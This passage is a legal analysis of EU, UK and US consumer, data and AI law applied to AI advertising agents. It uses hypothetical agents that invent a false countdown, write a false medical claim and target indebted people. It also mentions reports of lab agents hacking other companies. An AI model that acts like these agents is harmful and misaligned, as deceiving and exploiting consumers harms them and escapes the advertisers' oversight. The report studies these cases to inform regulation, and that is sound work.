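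US regulators have already disagreed about a version of this argument. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies an almost identical unfairness test to lenders. In 2017 it decided it was unfair to make payday loans without checking whether people could repay, partly because borrowers could not predict their own chances of getting stuck in debt. In 2020, under new leadership, it revoked that part of the rule and decided that a general understanding of the risk was enough. The lender could also cite a study by the law professor Ronald Mann, in which about 60% of payday borrowers accurately predicted when they would be debt-free. But the study would help the lender less if software were seeking out the other 40%.

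The Unfairness Statement gives the FTC another argument, because it lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among unfair practices. Its example is selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. In the case it cites, the FTC banned the ads because it did not trust a disclosure to protect such people. But those cures were fake, and the FTC promised to use this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. An accurate ad that reaches someone at a bad moment is not very coercive. The FTC would do better to focus on the loans and argue that it is unfair to keep lending to people whose records at the company show they are unlikely to repay.

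The argument about hidden weaknesses is strongest when people don't know about their own. A borrower in arrears knows it, but someone who has early dementia or is unusually suggestible may have no reason to be on guard. The FTC's test has no list of protected vulnerabilities, so it could cover suggestible people whom point (b) of the EU ban leaves out. The FTC would still have to prove a substantial injury, and somebody would have to discover which weakness the software had found.

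### Advertisers, toolmakers and platforms

An advertiser is responsible for its ads, including those written by software. Agencies and other intermediaries can be liable too. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), LeadClick managed a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. An appeals court held it liable because it knew about the deception, had the authority to control it and took part in it. An agency that runs the capsule seller's agent and reads its reports could be in a similar position.

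Makers of AI tools face less risk from the FTC than they did in 2024. That year the agency brought a case against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. The FTC said the tool added specific details that users hadn't supplied, and that some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. It accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of unfairly offering a service whose likely use was deception. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. The final order barred Rytr from selling a review generator.

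On 22 December 2025 the FTC set that order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Critics had pointed out that the complaint identified no fake review that anyone had posted. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency has since cited the decision as evidence of its restraint.

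The reversal probably doesn't fully protect the capsule seller's vendor. Rytr produced text that a customer might or might not publish, whereas the vendor's agent wrote a false medical claim, showed it to people and spent more on it when it sold capsules. *Neovi* suggests that a company can be responsible when it carries out the harmful act through its own system. But the FTC now seems unlikely to sue anyone just for selling an agent that could deceive people. The EU's rules are stricter on this point because they require a provider to prevent reasonably likely misuse before selling the system.

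Platforms have an additional defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection does not cover material the service helped develop, and courts test this by asking whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

Courts have begun to consider how that boundary applies to ad tools. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an appeals court refused to apply Section 230 to claims that Facebook's targeting tools let advertisers exclude people from housing ads because of traits such as race. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers had used the image of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest to sell fake investments. The judge let the case proceed because the parties disputed whether Meta's software had merely carried the ads or had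 helped shape their content. Both were early rulings, and neither found the company liable.

If a platform's assistant writes the clothing shop's countdown, Section 230 is a weak defence because the platform helped create the falsehood. The defence is stronger if the platform only delivers the lender's ad to people in arrears, but appeals courts disagree on whether Section 230 covers delivery by algorithm. The Third Circuit decided in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations are its own speech and so are not protected, while the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that arranging other people's content with an algorithm is part of publishing it.

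### The free-speech objection

The US Constitution protects truthful advertising. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test from 1980, a government that restricts it must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. The choice of audience can be protected too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing. The lender could argue that the FTC is trying to do the same by punishing a truthful ad because of who saw it.

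The other two advertisers cannot rely on this objection, because false or misleading commercial speech has no such protection. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a think tank's submission to the FTC, describes the agency's lawsuit against Agora Financial over a book that recommended a method for treating diabetes. The court declined to assess the book's medical advice, but said that it would have had to check the claims if the company had been selling a medical product, as the capsule seller is.

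The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours light regulation, objects to unfairness cases over inaccurate chatbot answers because they would treat speech as the injury. That is a reasonable concern about chatbots. In the lender's case, the best reply is that the injury comes from the loan, and a debt is not speech. An order requiring the lender to check whether borrowers could repay would leave it free to advertise to anyone. A rule against showing loan ads to people behind on payments would be much easier to challenge, and might also stop them from hearing about cheaper loans.

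### The July 2026 proposal on steering AI answers

The FTC's newest document on AI, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is about deception and has little to do with ordinary ads. It followed an order from President Trump, and the two sitting commissioners voted to publish it for comment on 1 July. The FTC believes AI companies have led people to expect the best answer a system can give, so a company may deceive its users if it secretly steers answers towards objectives they would not expect. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception, and a company can avoid liability with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect.

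The FTC's (2026) main target is political. It asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and suggested that federal law overrides a Colorado AI law where the two conflict. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

Critics from different camps have attacked the proposal. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't police promises of objectivity without judging what is objective, and that the Constitution doesn't let it do so. EPIC, in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), rejects the idea that a company could deceive people by complying with a state's AI law, and says that only Congress can override such laws. Sayyed agrees that people deserve to know when a system pursues goals other than theirs. But he says the FTC assumes rather than shows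 what consumers expect, treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as binding promises, and exempts refusals made for safety while condemning those made for ideology. He would apply one neutral rule to every hidden objective.

A neutral rule would cover hidden advertising. The draft's prohibition applies "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else", so a chatbot that recommends a worse loan because the lender paid for it would fit the theory well. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that this may be deceptive, as it is when a search engine presents a paid result as an ordinary one. The FTC could bring such a case without the new statement. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls for governments to go further and regulate commercial influence in AI systems directly.

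The theory is hard to apply to the three campaigns. People who ask a chatbot for advice may expect it to be on their side, but they don't expect that of a jacket ad. PPC Land suggests that the proposal also matters for AI bidding systems and ad generators. This seems right mainly when the advertiser is the victim, for example if a platform promises to maximise a shop's sales while its assistant secretly favours the platform's own profits.

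The proposal was not final at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final statement would not bind courts, because it would only explain how the agency interprets existing law. It would also let companies comply simply by disclosing the sponsorship clearly and persistently, even if the disclosure hardly changes what people choose.

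## Which other laws catch what the bans miss?

The clothing shop's false countdown is illegal throughout the EU under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), though it probably escapes Article 5 of the AI Act because no single buyer loses much. For ordinary advertising, the directive is usually more useful than the AI Act because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm or that the software is an AI system. The AI Act leaves consumer law in place, so authorities can use both. The lender is harder to catch because its ads are true. Several other laws cover part of its conduct, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) does less about it than one might expect.

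### Consumer law without a harm threshold

The European Commission describes the UCPD as a "general safety net". The directive applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, and prohibits unfair practices in four ways.

| Rule | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|
| Blacklist | The practice is on a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances |
| Misleading practices | The business gave false or misleading information, or hid something important, and this was likely to change the average consumer's decision |
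| Aggressive practices | The business used harassment, coercion or undue influence, and this was likely to impair people's freedom of choice significantly and change their decision |
| General rule | The business fell short of the care expected of an honest trader, and this was likely to distort people's behaviour materially |

The blacklist saves regulators the most work. One entry bans falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". To rely on it, a regulator only has to prove that the timer restarts and the price stays the same, without a sales test on 43,000 visitors.

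The shop could object that nobody used the countdown "in order to" hurry anyone, since the assistant found it by trial and error. That argument would probably fail, because the directive lets courts stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence, and the separate rule on misleading practices doesn't contain the words "in order to". A false statement about a price advantage breaks that rule if it is likely to affect customers' decisions, and the shop's own figures suggest that this one is.

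The blacklist also covers false claims that a product can cure illnesses. The capsule ad would be misleading even if the seller argued that it doesn't promise a cure, because it offers an alternative to tablets that only control blood pressure. EU food law also forbids sellers from claiming that a food supplement treats a disease, so even good evidence for the capsule would not make this ad lawful.

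The lender's conduct fits best under aggressive practices, which include undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to put pressure on them, and courts can consider whether a business exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives the example of a lender that knows a consumer has been unable to pay another lender and targets that consumer to exploit the situation. The Danish ombudsman's decision against payday lenders that aimed ads at people interested in gambling gives this reading some support.

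However, the directive refers to a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". The Danish lenders selected gamblers themselves, whereas this lender left the choice to its agent. No court appears to have decided whether a company is aware of a pattern that only its software has found. A court should probably hold that it is, because the lender would be aware of the pattern if an employee had found it and moved the budget.

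### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, already covers. That exception covers most tricks that platforms play on shoppers. The countdown falls outside Article 25 anyway, because a shop that sells only its own clothes is not an online platform.

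Article 25 may help advertisers more than the UCPD does, since the UCPD protects only consumers. Suppose the clothing shop's owner had seen a bright "recommended" button that let the assistant apply its own suggestions, with the alternative hidden three menus down. The owner could argue that the platform had manipulated them into giving up control. A European advertiser in Bookshop.org's position might make a similar argument if a platform altered its ad without asking. Consumers would benefit indirectly if more advertisers kept the power to approve changes.

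Two other rules restrict ad targeting. Article 26(3) bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) bars them from showing ads based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. A regulator does not have to prove manipulation or harm to enforce either rule.

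Sensitive data can include information that only implies something about a person. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine counts as health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. If the capsule seller's agent chose its audience from people who had ordered blood-pressure tablets, the platform would probably break Article 26(3) by showing them the ad, regardless of the ad's content.

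Debt is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so neither rule stops a platform from using people's postcodes and what they read about rent arrears to find customers for the lender.

The DSA's practical effect on advertising is also hard to judge. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) finds that the law has not yet shown how well large platforms prevent their ad systems from harming people. According to the study, the spread of AI could worsen the conflict between the advertising market and the aims of EU law.

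### Can a vulnerable person consent to targeting?

Data protection law restricts what companies do with people's data, even if every ad is true. An English case tested whether the law protects people whose judgment is impaired. Between 2017 and 2019, Sky Betting and Gaming placed cookies on the devices of a problem gambler known as RTM, processed his data and sent him marketing. RTM sued, arguing that this had made him gamble and lose more.

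In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM because the company lacked his valid consent, as Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025) reports. RTM had taken deliberate steps to indicate consent, but the judge found that his gambling problem had compromised his autonomy too much for that consent to be valid. On that reasoning, the lender could have lost the right to use a borrower's data because she was too desperate to choose freely when she clicked "accept".

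The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026. According to the court's official summary, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person clearly signalled agreement and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to consent. The court also rejected an argument, made by both Sky Betting and the UK's data protection regulator, that it matters whether the company knew of the gambling problem. It sent the case back to the High Court, so RTM may still win.

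The appeal ruling is practical because a website cannot assess each visitor's state of mind before showing a cookie banner. But it means that an agent can select people for their vulnerability without affecting the validity of their consent, so claimants will need other arguments. If the lender's banner mentioned only "relevant offers", a borrower could argue that she never gave informed consent to having her reading about rent arrears used to sell her a loan. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), thinks the court's side remarks may have opened a different line of argument against companies. Data protection law also requires companies to use data fairly, for example, and a use can be unfair even if the person agreed to it.

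The judgment interprets legislation that came largely from the EU, but it doesn't bind courts there. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities are more helpful to the lender's customers. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and companies often need explicit consent to make them. Most targeted ads don't have a significant enough effect to count. But as an example of ads that can, the authorities described someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for high-interest loans, takes one out and falls further into debt.

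That is very close to what the lender's agent does. The lender could reply that its software only decided to show an ad, and that the borrower decided to borrow. That argument is reasonable for a single ad, but weaker if the agent targeted the same person every night for a week before payday.

### UK consumer law and AI agents

If the three advertisers also sold to British customers, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 would apply to them. Its consumer rules replaced the UK's version of the UCPD in April 2025 and prohibit much the same conduct. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age, health or credulity, so someone in arrears could count as vulnerable without belonging to a particular group.

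The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The capsule seller therefore couldn't avoid responsibility for its agent's ads by blaming the vendor.

In the guidance's example of an agent that runs a marketing campaign, the business should train the agent to give accurate prices and product information and to advertise only genuine offers. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the campaign, especially the messages the public sees, and the business should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflow if something goes wrong. None of the three advertisers did this. A weekly review would probably have caught the capsule ad, and a reviewer would have spotted the problem with the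 countdown within five minutes on the product page. The reviewer would have missed the lender's problem unless they also looked at who was seeing the ads.

The CMA recommends A/B testing as one way to check an agent before deployment. That is sensible if the test measures accuracy or complaints, but the clothing shop's assistant adopted the countdown because it increased sales in a test. The CMA itself warns of agents whose dark patterns increase sales while leaving consumers worse off, in a research paper described in Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

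### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The DFA would turn the UCPD's main prohibitions into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would also add nearly twenty specific obligations for digital markets, and breaking any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

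Article 5(3) would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The UCPD mentions "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", while the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the person's judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and does not depend on belonging to a category.

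This would close a gap left by the short list of groups in the AI Act's ban on exploitation. A recently bereaved man belongs to none of the listed groups, but his grief might well impair his judgment. Someone who runs short of money two days before payday may still fall outside the new definition, since this happens to many people every month.

The wider definition would mainly affect whose reaction a court considers. Businesses could still advertise to vulnerable people. Suppose the lender's ad, which promises money in ten minutes and gives the interest rate in small print, would mislead few people with time to read it but many who face eviction on Friday. If the agent has targeted people facing eviction, a court could judge the ad by its likely effect on them. A lender that displayed the rate prominently would face much less legal risk.

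Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to every business with a website or app and has no exception for practices that consumer law covers. The clothing shop's page would therefore come under a general ban on dark patterns for the first time.

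This changes little for the false countdown. It would matter more if the assistant found a tactic that involved no lie, such as a real ten-minute discount with a flashing timer that made the "no thanks" button hard to find. A regulator could perhaps challenge that tactic under the UCPD, but would have to fit it into rules that legislators wrote in 2005 with salespeople in mind.

The proposal also has a blacklist of 62 practices. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, by Dolejš, lists ten of them as dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add to the list of dark patterns without a new law. But an optimiser may find a new trick within hours, so the general ban is likely to matter more than the list. Sibony and colleagues would let the Commission update the whole blacklist, including practices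 outside digital markets. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the EU's treaties allow the Commission to extend outright bans in this way.

### Profiled ads and "reasonable certainty"

Article 12 would extend the DSA's two targeting rules to businesses other than platforms. These businesses could not target ads by using sensitive data to profile people, or by profiling anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the business knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

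Neither law sets a percentage for "reasonable certainty". A customer's stated date of birth would presumably be enough, but a liking for a certain band would not. Businesses have no duty to process extra personal data to find out a customer's age. This exception makes sense, because requiring all shops to check their visitors' ages would lead them to collect far more personal data.

The threshold works poorly for software that targets groups. Suppose the clothing shop's assistant learns that teenagers are the easiest to rush into buying, and uses tastes and browsing times to pick an audience of 10,000 people, each with a 60% chance of being a minor. If those chances are independent, the audience almost certainly includes about 6,000 minors. But the rule concerns what the shop knows about the individual consumer, and the shop is only 60% sure about each one. It could therefore aim a campaign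 mainly at minors without knowing with reasonable certainty that any particular recipient is a minor.

A court could reduce this problem by treating what the software has inferred as something the company knows. If the assistant's records put a visitor's age at 15 with 95% confidence, the shop should not avoid liability because no employee read them. This approach would require no new data, but it wouldn't help with an assistant that never estimates age and simply favours whoever buys, which is how many optimisers work.

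For the lender, the more serious problem is that Article 12 doesn't mention vulnerable adults. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred an option that included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 doesn't include this ban. The result is a strange difference between prices and ads. The lender could break Article 13 if it used profiling to charge people in arrears 120 euros a month when everyone else paid 100, but neither article applies if it charges everyone 100 euros and uses profiling only to find the people in arrears.

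The advertising industry makes the best argument for leaving out the wider ban. The trade association IAB Austria objects to restrictions based on "dynamic vulnerability" or emotional distress, according to medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its vice-president, Rut Morawetz, argues that a company could recognise each user's feelings in real time only by collecting exactly the data that the GDPR protects.

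That objection is strong against a rule about passing moods but weak in the lender's case, because the lender already knows which customers took out a second loan to repay the first. If such loans are much more common among the people its agent finds than among other borrowers, the lender can see the problem without reading anyone's emotions. A narrower rule could require sellers of risky products to check the results of their targeting this way.

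Financial law may fill part of the gap. Since 20 November 2026, member states have had to apply a consumer credit directive adopted in 2023. It requires lenders to assess whether a borrower is likely to repay, and generally bars them from lending if not. It also allows countries to ban ads that emphasise how quickly people can get credit, such as a promise of money in ten minutes. The DFA would keep an existing exception that lets national governments set stricter rules for financial services, so a country could also forbid lenders to target people in arrears.

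### Agents that buy for consumers

The DFA's rules on AI agents cover agents that act for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 covers software that businesses offer to consumers and that can conclude contracts on the consumers' behalf. A campaign agent also makes deals when it buys ad space, but it does so for the advertiser, so Article 26 would not apply to it.

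When consumers first use a shopping agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. Whatever they chose, if the agent's provider was paid for proposing the contract or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to stop, disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation. Dolejš reports that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the impact assessment cites, sees this disclosure as a way to prevent "double agents".

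If the jacket's maker paid a shopping agent's provider five euros per sale, the proposal would bar the agent from quietly buying the jacket, even for someone who had authorised it to buy clothes without asking. The rule would stop some unwanted purchases, but the e-book experiment suggests that disclosure alone is weak protection. CMS's *AI shopping agents* warns that an agent could also put a false countdown next to its request for approval, or claim that thousands of people with the same preferences had seen the product. Article 10 should cover such tricks if the agent's screen counts as an online interface. Article 26 would not cover loans because it excludes financial services.

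### Consumer groups and industry

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, supports the proposal because it sets clearer limits on what businesses may do. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the digital rights group EDRi in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but says it still leaves too much of the work to users. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), calls it a patchwork that leaves consumers exposed to online tracking and the trade in personal data. His criticism fits the lender's case best, because the proposal would not restrict most uses of the records the lender's agent relies on.

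Companies that sell online or carry ads tend to think the EU has enough rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, objects that the proposed Digital Fairness Act overlaps with existing laws despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). IAB Austria wants authorities to enforce and evaluate the current rules before adding more.

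The overlap argument has merit for the countdown and the capsule ad, because both already break the UCPD. If authorities rarely act against false countdowns today, a second ban will not by itself make them act more often. But the argument doesn't apply to manipulative pages that contain no lie, or to non-platform businesses that profile children, so the proposal would add something in those cases.

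Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates the DFA and its companion proposal on enforcement could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year, or about 30 euros for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the estimate includes the value of lost time. Many of the practices are already illegal, so part of the saving depends on whether authorities use their new powers.

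## Can the authorities enforce these rules?

EU authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but there is no public sign that any has used it against manipulation or exploitation. Consumer authorities have a better record, mostly against false claims that anyone can see. In the United States, the FTC brings many deception cases, but recovering money for victims has been harder since 2021. The capsule seller and the clothing shop therefore run some risk of getting caught, and the lender runs much less.

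### Who enforces Article 5

Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the AI Act, by 2 August 2025. The bans had applied for six months by then.

Denmark was the first country to pass the law needed to implement the AI Act, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025). Its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces five of the bans in Article 5, including those on manipulation and exploitation, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In France, the media regulator and the consumer protection directorate share enforcement of these two bans, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce Article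 5 in the financial services it regulates, and the media regulator and the data protection authority would each enforce part of the rest.

This division gives some cases to authorities with relevant experience. The French consumer directorate already knows how to recognize misleading ads, and a central bank understands loans better than a telecoms regulator does. But an Irish borrower who saw the lender's ad on a social network might not know which of three authorities to complain to.

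There appears to be no public count of how many people the 27 countries have assigned to this work. Hiring people who can examine a campaign agent takes a government much longer than naming an authority.

### From a complaint to an EU-wide ban

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a victim, a competitor or a consumer group, can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. By contrast, the GDPR lets people go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint.

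The table shows how a case against the agent's vendor could proceed under Articles 79 and 81 if a pharmacist complained about the capsule ad.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The authority checks whether the agent complies with the Act | None |
| Correction | The authority orders the vendor to fix the agent or withdraw it | At most 15 working days |
| National ban | If the vendor does too little, the authority restricts or bans the agent in its own country and notifies the Commission and other member states | "Without undue delay" |
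| Objections | Another country or the Commission can object | 30 days in Article 5 cases |
| Union safeguard procedure | If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified; other countries must then act too, or the first must lift its ban | 60 days from the notification in Article 5 cases |

The stages after the evaluation could take about three months, which is fast for EU law. But the evaluation itself has no deadline, and it covers all the difficult questions about technique, distortion and harm. By the time an authority has answered them, the agent may have replaced the offending ad with another.

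The procedure resembles a product recall because legislators modelled it on product safety law. It suits the vendor reasonably well, since the vendor can change its agent for every customer at once. It suits the lender less well, since the lender sells no AI product and could end the violation by changing one goal setting. The procedure also covers only systems that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The capsule ad clearly endangers health, but an authority would have to argue that exploiting people in debt infringes their rights.

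An authority can also impose a fine. The maximum for violating Article 5 is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 sets the limit at the lower of the two. A clothing shop with an annual turnover of 2 million euros could pay at most 140,000 euros.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, added new bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The regulation's changes to enforcement matter more for advertising. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has, with a few exceptions, been the only authority that can enforce the Act against providers of two kinds of system: those built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer,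 and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new text.

Meta's delivery system should therefore come under the AI Office. The clothing shop's assistant should too, if a company like Meta or Google built both the assistant and its model. But the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group, so the shop itself remains under its national authority's supervision. National authorities also supervise the lender and the capsule seller's vendor, assuming they built their agents on another company's model.

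One campaign could thus require two investigations. If the lender's agent chose the postcodes and the platform's software then found the people in arrears within them, a national authority would examine the first decision and the AI Office the second. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the platform, and the AI Office must reply within four months but can refuse.

Central supervision has advantages. A platform that serves all of Europe faces one investigator instead of 27, and the AI Office has strong powers. It can order a company to keep records, explain its system, and give access to it. It can also appoint outside experts, inspect premises, and impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on violations and any fines.

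The AI Office can use the information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it found that a platform's assistant had spread false countdowns but that no buyer had suffered significant harm, a consumer authority might have to gather the same evidence again.

The Commission is still writing some of the procedural rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that under a draft from October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. That would help in long investigations, but it would not recover test logs that a company had deleted before anyone ordered it to keep them.

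The AI Office is also small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, the Associated Press reported (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Their work also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so advertising is unlikely to come first.

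### The record so far

The clearest sign of Article 5 enforcement so far comes from Denmark. In September, the Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. The agency enforces five bans, so the inspections may not have concerned manipulation. They could instead have checked, for example, whether telemarketers use AI to read their employees' emotions. A news search for Article 5 cases found no open case or decision on manipulation or exploitation anywhere in the EU, though a single search could miss a quiet national inquiry.

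The AI Act's first major test concerns hacking, not manipulation. The AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

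Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is further along. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under that law, 120 million euros, on the social network X for the deceptive design of its blue tick, gaps in its public ad archive, and obstacles it had placed in the way of researchers. The case had taken almost two years. That month the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its own ad archive. These cases should make it easier for outsiders to find bad ads, but neither was about an ad that manipulated someone.

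National consumer authorities have dealt with conduct much closer to that of the three campaigns. In a joint check of 399 online shops, published in January 2023, they found 42 with fake countdown timers. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Epic Games about 1.1 million euros over sales practices aimed at children in *Fortnite*, where timers falsely suggested that many items would soon disappear from the shop. In 2025 the French authority fined the fashion retailer Shein 40 million euros, largely over false discounts. These authorities are a far greater risk to the clothing shop than the AI Office is.

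But most of these cases involved something an official could see on a website. The Danish action against lenders that targeted gamblers is an exception, and it began after Meta disclosed how advertisers had chosen their audiences. If software had chosen those audiences by itself, the disclosure might have shown nothing suspicious.

Contested cases also take years, and a campaign agent can try hundreds of tactics in that time. The Italian authority fined Compass Banca in 2019, and the EU's Court of Justice clarified the law five years later. The Trento supermarket's laptop promotion ran in 2008, and the court ruled on it in 2013.

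### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

National authorities enforce EU consumer law today, and the Commission mostly coordinates them. The DFA and a companion regulation would let the Commission itself investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases, national laws would still have to set the maximum fine at no less than 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or 2 million euros if turnover is unknown.

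The Commission wants to replace the directive with a regulation mainly so that it can enforce the rules itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A directive requires governments to pass their own laws. A shop that uses a false countdown in France and Germany therefore breaks a French law and a German one, and the Commission cannot enforce either. A regulation binds companies directly, so the Commission can enforce the same text across the EU.

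The new power would suit a case against a large platform whose assistant had spread false countdowns to thousands of shops across Europe. Unlike under Article 5, the Commission would not have to prove significant harm. The power would be of little use against smaller advertisers. Under the current rules on cooperation, an infringement has a Union dimension only if it affects at least two thirds of member states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the EU's population. French and Belgian authorities would still handle a case against a lender that operates only in those two countries.

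### The FTC's staff and priorities

The FTC covers the whole country and has decades of practice, but it has recently lost money and staff. Its appropriation fell by about a tenth, from $425.7 million in 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026. The FTC reports that it employed the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025. Congress funded 1,100 for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*.

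The FTC has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts for 2027, 583 of them in consumer protection, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* had proposed reducing consumer protection to 551 posts. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The privacy and identity protection team, which has perhaps the most relevant experience of targeting, would have 71 people.

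In the 2025 fiscal year, the FTC filed 40 consumer protection lawsuits in federal court and added more than 9.2 million reports from the public to its database, or about one lawsuit for every 230,000 reports. The agency has to be very selective, even though many of the reports concern unwanted calls and one lawsuit can cover millions of people.

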